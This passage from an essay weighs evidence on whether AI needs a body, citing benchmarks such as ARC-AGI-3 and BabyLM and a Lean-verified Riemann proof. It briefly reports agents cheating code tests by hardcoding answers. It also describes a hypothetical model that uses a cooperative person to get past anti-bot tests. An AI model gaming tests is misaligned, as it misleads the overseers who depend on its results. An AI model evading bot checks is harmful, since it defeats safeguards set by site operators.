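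GPT-4 may have done better because it had learned from images. If so, it should have improved most on questions closely related to sight, and it did. In the 2025 version, how closely a question was related to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. GPT-4 also got better at rating touch, so learning from one sense may help with another.

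But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, most of them secret, and Gemini had also learned from images yet did not reach the human standard on any sensory question. The study is therefore good evidence that the text-only models of 2023 had a poor grasp of the senses, but weaker evidence that this was because they had not learned from images. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome the study mainly as a way to separate what language and the senses each contribute to concepts, since people nearly always experience the two together.

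### Newer models

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer models. In one experiment, the models rated how strongly 751 nouns relate to 14 kinds of experience, including five sensory ones and the experience of moving oneself. The table shows how well some of the models' ratings correlated with people's.

| Model | Sensory ratings | Self-motion ratings |
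|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B (text only) | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (text and images) | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The leading models now rate sensory experience much as people do. The two Qwen models are the same size and come from the same company, but the one that learned only from text matched people's sensory ratings far better than the one that had also learned from images. This shows that a model can make human-like sensory ratings without images, though not that images do harm, since the models' training may have differed in other ways. Size seems to matter more than training on images. Within Google's Gemma family, the correlation with people's sensory ratings rose from −0.09 in a small model to 0.70 in a larger one.

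The models might have memorized the human ratings, which had been public since 2017. But then they should also have done well on the ratings for self-motion, which came from the same study.

Language models are still weak on movement, and larger models were not reliably better at it. This experiment had only one question about movement, but the result agrees with what Xu and colleagues found on five. They suggest two explanations. People may seldom write about how their bodies move, which would be a gap in the text, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having moved, which would limit what text can teach. These experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

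The models did much worse when they had to produce their own associations. Chlapanis and colleagues gave them 293 abstract nouns and asked for four things that came to mind for each. For "sympathy," the four might be "hug, friends, joy, sun." People mentioned feelings and other inner states in about 33% of their answers, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in about 14% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 8%. The models gave more answers that were only verbally related to the word. Across all the words, no model's pattern of answers correlated with people's above 0.38, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97.

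A model can often rate how strongly a word relates to a feeling when asked, but it is less likely than a person to mention the feeling unprompted. Possible reasons include its lack of a body and the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Two models without this training gave somewhat more human-like answers, but they needed more examples to do the task, and those examples may have influenced their answers. Telling the leading models to recall their own experiences of a word made their answers less human-like.

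*Symbols and grounding in large language models* sensibly argues that if nobody can measure a difference between what grounded and ungrounded systems have learned, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters. By that rule, sensory ratings no longer provide much support for the claim that grounding matters, but movement and free association still do.

Broader comparisons also give mixed results. Qiu (2025) reports that models trained only to predict language can develop human-like concepts, which match people's judgments and patterns of brain activity. But *CogGym* (2026), which gives models the same experiments psychologists have run on people, found a gap. In its text-based experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's typical judgments, compared with 93% for a human reference group.

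### How many words a learner needs

A model with human-like knowledge may not have learned it as a person does. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that reading all the text used to train GPT-3 would take a person 20,000 years. Later models were trained on far more text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, so Llama 3.1 was trained on at least 100,000 times as many.

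Comparing how many words children and language models need is a little unfair to the model, because evolution has prepared children's brains for language and a model starts with random weights. A child also learns to speak well long before age 13, while the model learns dozens of languages and a great deal of law and chemistry. Still, the gap is so large that children's ability to see what people are talking about, act on it and get a response may help explain why they need so few words. Researchers can test this by giving a model only as many words as a child hears, then adding sight, action and responses one at a time.

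### One child's camera

In *Grounded Language Acquisition through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) gave a model part of what one child saw and heard, using 61 hours of video from a camera the child wore on and off between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered only about 1% of the child's waking life and yielded about 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly from the child's parents.

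The model had to learn which words went with which sights. One part of it turned each frame into a list of numbers, another part did the same for each utterance, and the training program scored how similar the two lists were. It then compared the score for the utterance that really went with a frame with the scores for other utterances. With three utterances, the probability the model gives to the right one is

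p = exp(s₁) ÷ [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃)]

where s₁ is the score of the right utterance. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, then p is about 0.67 and the penalty, −ln p, is about 0.41. As training reduces this penalty, the lists for a ball and for "Look at the ball" become more alike. Nobody tells the model which word names the ball, but "ball" turns up with balls more often than "look" does.

Vong and colleagues then showed the model a word and four frames from the child's videos, only one of which matched. Across 22 words, it chose correctly 62% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web did only slightly better. When the researchers scrambled which utterances went with which frames, accuracy fell almost to chance, so the model must have been using the connection between utterances and frames. It also recognized new examples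 of the objects against plain white backgrounds, but only 35% of the time.

The model resembles Held and Hein's passive kitten, which saw what its partner saw without doing the walking, but the model still learned. This supports the view of some participants at the Santa Fe workshop that a body mostly provides data, at least for learning the names of common objects. The model also needed no built-in knowledge of language.

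But the model got a lot of help from the child's body. The child had turned toward interesting things and picked them up, and the parents had talked about whatever the child was attending to. The researchers had also turned the speech into written words, while a baby has to work out where each word begins and ends. The model's score of 62% on 22 words is also well short of what a two-year-old can do. A fair test of whether the child's activity mattered would compare this model with one that learned from a camera on a stroller and the same amount of speech. Others have since built larger tests of learning from a camera wearer's point of view, including *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) and *EgoBabyVLM* (2026).

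### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to train the best language model they can on about as many words as a child encounters. The main contest allows up to 100 million words and a smaller one up to 10 million (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), one aim of the challenge is to find out which features of a child's situation make it possible to learn language from so few words.

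Many of the tests are about grammar. A model might be given "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks," and it passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. In the contest's first year, Alex Warstadt and colleagues reported that the winning models outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. A model can therefore learn a good deal of grammar without a body from about as many words as a child hears. However, *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the contest lets a model go through its text ten times and sets no limit on computing power. Counting repeats, a model can process a billion words, about ten times as many as a child hears.

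The contest also tests whether models learn as people do. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes two comparisons in the 2026 version. One compares the words that are hard for a model to predict with the words that people read slowly, and the other compares the order in which models and children learn words. In 2025, the organizers ranked models separately on how well they did tasks and how human-like they were, two goals that arguments about embodiment often confuse.

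Copying the conditions in which children learn has so far helped language models less than better engineering has. In the contest's first year, many entrants gave their models easy text before hard text, as a parent might, and most gained little or nothing from it. The model that won on tasks in the 10-million-word contest in 2025 learns by filling in missing words. Its advantage came from changing which words were missing as training went on.

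Adding images has also been disappointing. In 2024 the organizers introduced a contest for models that learned from both text and images, and Michael Hu and colleagues reported that no entry beat the models the organizers had supplied for comparison. This is weak evidence against the value of seeing, because learning from captioned pictures is very different from being a child who is handed a spoon and hears "spoon," and the entrants may not have found a good way to combine the two kinds of data.

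The contest also has an interaction track, its closest equivalent to a society, in which a small model learns from exchanges with a larger one. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a model trained only on conversations. It was good at picking the reply that fits a conversation but worse than other models on most of the standard tests. Further training by reinforcement learning, meant to resemble the feedback children get, had mixed or harmful effects.

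These results neither support nor refute the practical claim. Interaction helped the children in Roseberry's video-call experiment, but they and the adult could see each other, whereas two programs exchanging text have much less to communicate about. Nobody yet knows which parts of a child's situation would let a model learn from as little as a child does.

### Borrowed experience

These models all learned about the world from text written by people who had tasted lemons, stubbed their toes and argued with their neighbors. On this view, language models depend indirectly on the bodies and societies of the people who wrote that text.

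If that's right, models should know most about the experiences people often describe and least about the ones they leave out. Models' weakness on movement fits this, if Xu and colleagues are right that people seldom describe movement. It would also mean that people could teach models more about an experience by writing about it more.

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini further training on people's ratings of how much they experience various things through each sense and body part, then tested it on other words. Before the training, its ratings for sight were almost unrelated to people's, with a correlation of −0.08. Afterwards, 7 of its 11 correlations were above 0.8. Training on Dutch ratings also improved its ratings of English words, including those for movement, even though the Dutch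 data covered only the senses.

The improvement depended on the form of the training. When the researchers taught the model similar information through questions and answers, its ratings barely improved, and on 5 of the 11 scales they didn't improve at all. A person who learns that shouting involves the mouth can use that fact in a conversation, a quiz or a rating. The model had learned the useful skill of predicting ratings, but it may not have learned much more about shouting.

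The evidence therefore fits the idea of borrowed experience fairly well. Harnad suggests something similar when he attributes part of ChatGPT's coherence to constraints built into human language at scale. People often use the idea to defend embodiment, but accepting it means giving up much of the case for embodiment. The octopus example was meant to show that no amount of text could convey what the words were about. If a model has borrowed people's experience by reading, then text can convey a good deal of that experience, and the body and society it came from need not be the learner's own.

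People also learn from experiences they haven't had themselves. Blind people learn about color from sighted people, and children who can't walk learn about a room partly by asking. They can connect what they hear to senses they do have, which a text-only model can't. The Qwen model's sensory ratings suggest this connection matters less than most people would have guessed, at least for answering questions about the senses.

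Defenders of embodiment can reply that secondhand experience is no substitute for a learner's own. *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (2024) argues that symbols have to be grounded in a learner's own history of acting in a world shared with others. On that view, a model could answer every question about lemons correctly and still not know what "lemon" means. This is the in-principle claim again, which no test score could refute.

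A more modest reply is that somebody must have had a body, though not necessarily the learner. That is true of every language model, but it is also true of a pocket calculator, since people with bodies designed it. The reply is informative about learning only if we can identify what a learner can't borrow from others. One candidate is the ability to learn from little experience, which models have not picked up from reading about children. Another is knowledge that nobody has written down, such as exactly how hard to grip a wet glass. The learner may also face a situation that is new to everyone, where it has no experience to borrow and has to try things itself.

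## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

Giving a model a game that nobody has written about is one way to see how it copes when it can't draw on other people's experience. Researchers have returned to simple video games for this purpose, using them as tests rather than for training. An Atari agent practices one game for a long time and is then scored on how well it plays. In ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games released in March 2026, a model sees each game for the first time during the test. It isn't told the rules or the goal, and its score depends on how few actions it needs to work them out and win.

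Chollet, whose 2017 essay played down what a better brain could do alone, co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the ARC-AGI tests. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a learner picks up new skills. The first two tests were sets of static puzzles. Models eventually got good at them, perhaps because they had trained on similar puzzles rather than because they had become better at learning new skills. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that a developer can have a model invent and solve millions of such puzzles and then train on the solutions. The reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 translated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the tests' own color code, although that code wasn't in the prompt. This suggests that Gemini 3 had seen such puzzles in training.

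### What the player sees

Each screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing happens between moves except short animations. Every game has at least six levels, starting with an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line, and the player has to cover every yellow target. Its third level adds a mirror line that the player can move.

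The designers let the games rely only on knowledge they think people have very early in life: that objects hold together and persist, that some things are inside others, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They ban letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go." Dubey's players relied on such clues to finish a platform game quickly, so prior knowledge gives people less of an advantage in ARC-AGI-3.

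The designers also tried to make every game new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. After the introductory levels, pressing buttons at random should win no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

Anyone can play 25 of the games online. Another 55 are semi-private, and ARC Prize uses these for its official scores. The last 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them.

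### Counting actions

To find out how many actions people need, the foundation paid members of the public $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. In total, 486 people tried 414 candidate games, also without instructions. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means somebody solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

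The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, or the higher of the two middle values if there are two. The score for a level is:

S = min[1.15, (h ÷ a)²]

Here h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the agent took. If people need 20 actions and the agent needs 40, it scores (20 ÷ 40)² = 0.25, or 25%. If it also needs 20, it scores 100%. If it wins in 10, it scores 115% instead of 400%, because scores are capped to keep one lucky shortcut from distorting the result. (The formula printed in the foundation's paper also squares the 1.15 cap, but the text gives 115% as the maximum.) The testing program stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as people typically need, so finishing a level just before that limit earns about 4%.

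Later levels count for more, so the weights in a six-level game are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 21, or about 29%. One that finishes all six levels but always takes twice as many actions as people scores only 25%. An agent can therefore understand a good deal about a game and still get a low score. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the overall score is the average across games.

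Most of the testers scored well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a lower figure for people, but the estimate is plausible, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish a level and squaring further lowers the score of anyone slower than the median.

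### From under 1% to 100%

In March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. A model that finished only the introductory level of every six-level game, using twice as many actions as people, would have scored 1.2%. By November, the leading models scored nearly perfectly in some conditions.

Most of these figures come from the foundation's paper, ARC Prize's *Results* and its posts on individual models, including *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Two of the November figures come from the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. He gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

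| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize lists the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the setup. It was probably an adapted one, since the listed score for GPT-6 matches that model's adapted score. ARC Prize also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%. Smaller models remain far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scored 2.8% in October.

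In its adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need more exploration than people even after they could solve the games. Once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

The score counts only actions in the game, though, with no limit on how long a model can reason between them. By that measure, GPT-6 Astra has better sample efficiency than people, but the 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, or about $340 a game, while the human testers earned about $13 for each game they tried, plus bonuses.

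### What a test setup supplies

To play a game, a language model needs a program, usually called a harness, to show it the screen, carry out the action it chooses and control how much of the past it can still see. In July, OpenAI's researchers wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, was so bad at small puzzle games. They found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only its past moves and short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen written as text has 4,096 cells, so the record had room for about 42 screens at most.

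OpenAI then kept the model's reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general settings of this kind, which any customer can use, but not setups built for the test.

ARC Prize now reports results for both conditions. The standard setup lets every model carry forward whatever notes it writes, while the adapted one uses the memory features that a developer built for its own models. With its reasoning effort set to "none," GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on the standard setup and 96.7% on the adapted one, so memory made far more difference than extra thinking. The adapted setup also seems the fairer comparison with people, who could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

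Some researchers give models much more help. In September, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced *Schema*, a system in which a model writes its theory of a game as a computer program that predicts the next screen from the current one and the chosen action. Schema runs this program on every past move and reports any wrong predictions, which the model uses to revise it. The model can then search for a winning sequence of moves inside its program, without using up any actions. Schema carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the real game does something the program didn't predict.

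The 2012 Atari program that planned ahead tried out its moves in the emulator itself, whereas a model using Schema has to work out the rules and write its own emulator, which is a form of world model. On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, a programming tool that already let it write code and keep notes, and 99.2% with Schema. It used 57% as many actions as people.

Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games in which people needed the most actions.

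| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Rules written in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checking against past moves | 62.3% |
| No searching ahead | 59.2% |
| No stopping after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

The last safeguard mattered most. In one game, the player has limited energy and can use each refueling station only once. Without the safeguard, the model assumed it could reuse a station and continued for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction, until it ran out of energy. In a game about fitting pieces together, the model did worse when it wrote in prose. It kept going back over the same rules and needed 1,219 actions on one level, compared with 279 when it wrote a program.

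### Learning, seeing and remembering

The rapid rise in scores makes it unclear whether the early models failed to learn the games or only failed to recognize what was on the screen. The standard setup presents a screen as rows of numbers, and a shape is much harder to recognize in 4,096 numbers than in a picture.

In October, Han and colleagues released VISTA, a system that shows the model pictures and lets it look back at any earlier screen and enlarge part of it. They added VISTA's features to the official setup one at a time and had GPT-5.6 Sol play the public games. Each row of the table keeps the features of the rows above it, except that pictures replace text from the second row on.

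| What the setup supplies | Score |
|---|---|
| Screens as text | 13.3% |
| Screens as pictures | 47.3% |
| More time and actions | 51.7% |
| One continuous conversation, summarized when it gets too long | 65.8% |
| Notes that the model keeps and revises | 70.1% |
| Earlier screens that it can look at again and enlarge | 94.1% |
| Exact color values of any cell | 99.0% |

The model was the same throughout, so its low official score is weak evidence about its ability to learn. The jump from 13.3% to 47.3% suggests that trouble perceiving the screens was a large part of the problem. But when Han and colleagues put the text screens back into the complete system, the model did about as well as with pictures, differing mainly in that it used more than twice as many tokens per game. A screen takes about 308 tokens as a picture and 4,000 as text, so switching to pictures may have helped partly by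 leaving room for more of the game's history.

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, August 2026) rewrote five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, without grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test in March, cleared every level of all five. It averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. The medians were 24 and 23, so both needed about the same number of steps on a typical level, and a few very slow levels probably raised the human average.

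Battleday and colleagues see this as a sign that much of the original difficulty lay in vision and spatial reasoning. The evidence is suggestive, but they couldn't copy the games exactly because some puzzles are spatial. Their setup also kept Gemini's reasoning and its full record of each game, so the model had a better memory as well as a display that was easier to interpret. The official score also came from the harder, semi-private games.

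The main part of DiG-bench, 70 other text games with stranger rules, shows that there was also a gap in learning. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, the player has to cross a barrier too wide for the available bridge, and can discover by experimenting that standing on a particular symbol triples the bridge's length. Many games include a sandbox for such experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro won only 18 of the 70 games, but it won 69 when the researchers told it the rules. It could therefore read the screens and plan its moves, but it usually failed to discover the rules. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, though some needed more than an hour.

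Newer models have narrowed this gap too. Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, on its highest setting, won 19 of the 21 public ones with a basic setup and all 21 with Schema.

No single explanation fits all the models. GPT-5.6 Sol could learn the ARC-AGI-3 games but had trouble seeing and remembering them. The March models had deeper problems. With a setup built at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

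### Practice on similar games

High scores might also reflect practice. Companies train models in many artificial environments, and Battleday and colleagues suspect that many short games now resemble something in the training data. Han and colleagues can't rule out that their models had trained on the public games. Training on those games can't easily explain the scores on the semi-private ones, but training on other puzzle games might still have helped.

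The Decoder describes some evidence for this from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Greg Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, replied that these results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

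The scores would still be meaningful if the model had practiced on other games. People also come to the test with years of experience, often including video games, and practice on many games may make a learner better at learning new ones. But the small number of actions would then show only that the model needs little experience of this particular game after a great deal of experience elsewhere.

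An agent without that background did much worse. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition, which used a small network and reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, scored 12.6% on three hidden games. The current test uses different games, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model's performance now depends mostly on what it learned beforehand, much of it from human writing.

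### No body, and no company

The models that beat the human baseline were situated but had no bodies. If quick learning in an unfamiliar environment is a sign of intelligence, their success is strong evidence against the claim that an agent needs its own body to be intelligent. It also limits the practical claim, because a body can hardly improve a score that is already 100%. It is much weaker evidence against the social claim, because the models started with language and knowledge from people.

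The games also leave out most situations in which having a body or other people around would be likely to matter. The designers made them turn-based to test reasoning instead of reflexes, so they lack the time pressure that the Atari robot faced. In some games a player can undo a mistake, and in all of them the worst outcome is having to restart. The player has nobody to imitate, teach or outwit. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, was impressed that GPT-6 Astra built symbolic models of the games, but wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the key question is how robust this ability is.

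ARC-AGI-3 games are also short. People usually need only a few minutes for one, and the designers aimed for no more than about 20. But some systems can already handle longer games. In MazeBench, where players explore a maze and collect gems, GPT-6 Astra with Schema kept making progress over tens of thousands of moves and matched the median of the top 50 human players, though it was alone in the maze.

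## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof found without a body

People usually finish an ARC-AGI-3 game in minutes, and they can start again if they get stuck. Mathematicians can also make as many attempts as they like, but some problems stay unsolved for generations. The Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, remained open until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's language model, Claude.

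### What the hypothesis states

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part and can be drawn as a point on a plane. The sum gives a finite answer only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians extend the function in a standard way to every other point except s = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and these points are called the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2.

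This matters for prime numbers because the zeta function also equals a product with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a number near t has roughly a 1 in ln t chance of being prime. Adding up these chances gives an estimate, L(x), of how many primes there are up to x. If P(x) is the true number, the hypothesis implies that for every x from 2,657 upward:

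|P(x) − L(x)| < √x × ln x ÷ 8π

For example, there are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is about 78,628. The error is about 130, which is within the formula's limit of about 550. The hypothesis gives the best possible bound on this error, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*.

### Who did what

Alpöge and Claude worked together for months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a timeline that runs from October 6 to November 16 and begins with a result from OpenAI, a rival company. Alpöge saw a connection between that result and an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov.

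Stepanov's argument proves a hypothesis similar to Riemann's, about equations in finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero many times over at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If each solution accounts for at least 20 of them, there can be at most 50 solutions. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, which has no easy equivalent for ordinary whole numbers.

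Alpöge had been combining two ideas that worked in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real one. From there, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me." The main example is Claude's idea for using theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift could partly substitute for a repeated zero, and Claude suggested studying the primes up to X with a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. By this stage Alpöge was working outside his specialty, and he announced the proof before he had mastered all the mathematics in it.

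According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result seems to have needed its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent results from AI. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude couldn't prove the hypothesis, though it found a new result about the zeta function. Claude's failure fits the view that Alpöge's guidance was decisive, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI's October result did not exist yet and Claude may have improved in the meantime.

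### Checking 17 million lines

Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, instead of publishing an ordinary paper. The Lean version has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's short written summary read as if an insane person had written it, and that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

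The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), ruling out four ways it might have been wrong. Mathlib is a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean.

| Possible flaw | How they ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The formal statement isn't really the Riemann hypothesis | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib |
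| The code doesn't work | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| The code proves some other theorem | Two independent tools matched its theorem to Mathlib's statement |
| Lean accepted an invalid step | Several other checkers, in various programming languages, also accepted the proof |

Two of the checkers come with a proof, which relies on set theory, that they can never accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks on computers at the University of Waterloo and also found no errors. These checks also covered the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which gives similar control over more specific sets of primes, such as those ending in 7.

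On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed that this version proves the same theorems. But people still don't understand the proof well. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long and relies on 13 statements it doesn't prove.

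### A proof checker as an environment

Lean is an environment in much the same way that a turn-based game is. The agent sees what remains to be proved and writes a step. If Lean accepts the step, it shows what is left. Otherwise it returns an error, and the agent tries again.

Suppose an agent has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. It writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, and has to find a whole number k for which 2m + 2n = 2k. If it suggests k = m × n, Lean will reject any proof, because the two sides aren't always equal. If it then suggests k = m + n, Lean accepts the proof. The agent is situated, because it has acted, seen the result and corrected itself. But it has no body, not even a simulated one, and a mistake wastes only some computing time.

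Many agents can also share the work. In August 2026, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had already proved on paper. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's statements and proved them, all in eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

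Developers can use the same loop for reinforcement learning. When an agent revises a proof, its network's weights normally stay the same. In training, the checker's verdict becomes a reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to increase

J(w) = Σ π_w(y) × R(y), summed over all possible proofs y

Here w stands for the weights and π_w(y) is the probability that the model writes proof y. The reward R(y) is 1 if the checker accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't, so J(w) is the probability that the model's proof passes. Nobody has to show the model a correct proof or read the proofs it writes.

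Programming works similarly, with tests in place of Lean. But tests cover only some inputs, so the agents in Vaid's experiments could cheat by returning 8 for 3 + 4. A proof covers every case, so it is harder to fake. An agent could still try to prove a slightly different theorem or exploit a bug in the checker, but the four checks on Alpöge's proof guard against both.

### Grounding without a body

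Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that environments like this can be enough for intelligence. They draw on five published definitions of intelligence, including Chollet's, to identify four properties that together make an agent intelligent: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They then argue that an agent could have each of these without a body.

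Motivation requires an agent to prefer some situations to others. Symbols alone can't create such a preference, so Ma and Narayanan say it has to come from the agent's environment. In animals, it comes from the need to survive. But Ma and Narayanan see survival as just one difficult, long-term goal, and think a sufficiently complex digital environment could provide another.

They think prediction is the only property that needs no grounding, since language models learn to predict text from its statistics alone. To understand cause and effect, an agent must act and see what changes, which requires an environment with consistent rules but not a physical one. To learn from experience, it needs a way to tell better outcomes from worse ones and a method for reaching the better ones. Programs that learned chess and Go had both, as do language models that write their own training examples and keep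 only those a checker accepts.

Claude's work with Lean fits this description well, but the argument depends heavily on how embodiment is defined. Ma and Narayanan define it as presence in the physical world. By that definition, the hide-and-seek agents had no bodies, although they moved as simulated spheres. The distinction doesn't matter much here, because an agent playing chess or writing proofs doesn't have even a simulated body.

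Their use of "grounding" is a bigger problem. In Harnad's account, grounding connects symbols to things a learner can sense. Lean handles symbols only by their form, like his Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Claude can use Lean to check that a proof about primes is valid, even though Lean doesn't connect the word "prime" to anything outside mathematics. If grounding has to involve the senses, the proof suggests that an agent can do advanced mathematics with only the secondhand grounding of human text. If consistent feedback is enough, the claim that intelligence requires grounding means little more than that an intelligent agent needs feedback.

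Ma and Narayanan's definition of intelligence also leaves out feelings, consciousness and the ability to set one's own goals, which they consider human traits. It excludes physical intuition, such as a sense of how objects fall. Anyone who thinks intelligence includes knowing how to handle an unfamiliar object will reach a different conclusion, and they acknowledge that their argument depends on what the definition includes.

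Even if an agent could have each of the four properties without a body, it might not be able to have all four at once. To make it plausible that one agent could, Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that earns money online by fixing code and selling software. A cooperative person transfers the money and gets the model past tests designed to keep bots out. The model does all the thinking but relies on a person for anything that requires a body.

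They concede much of the practical claim. They expect that AI will probably arise first in embodied systems, and that a body may be the only feasible way to learn physical intuition. Their argument is therefore mainly against the in-principle claim.

### Learning from experience

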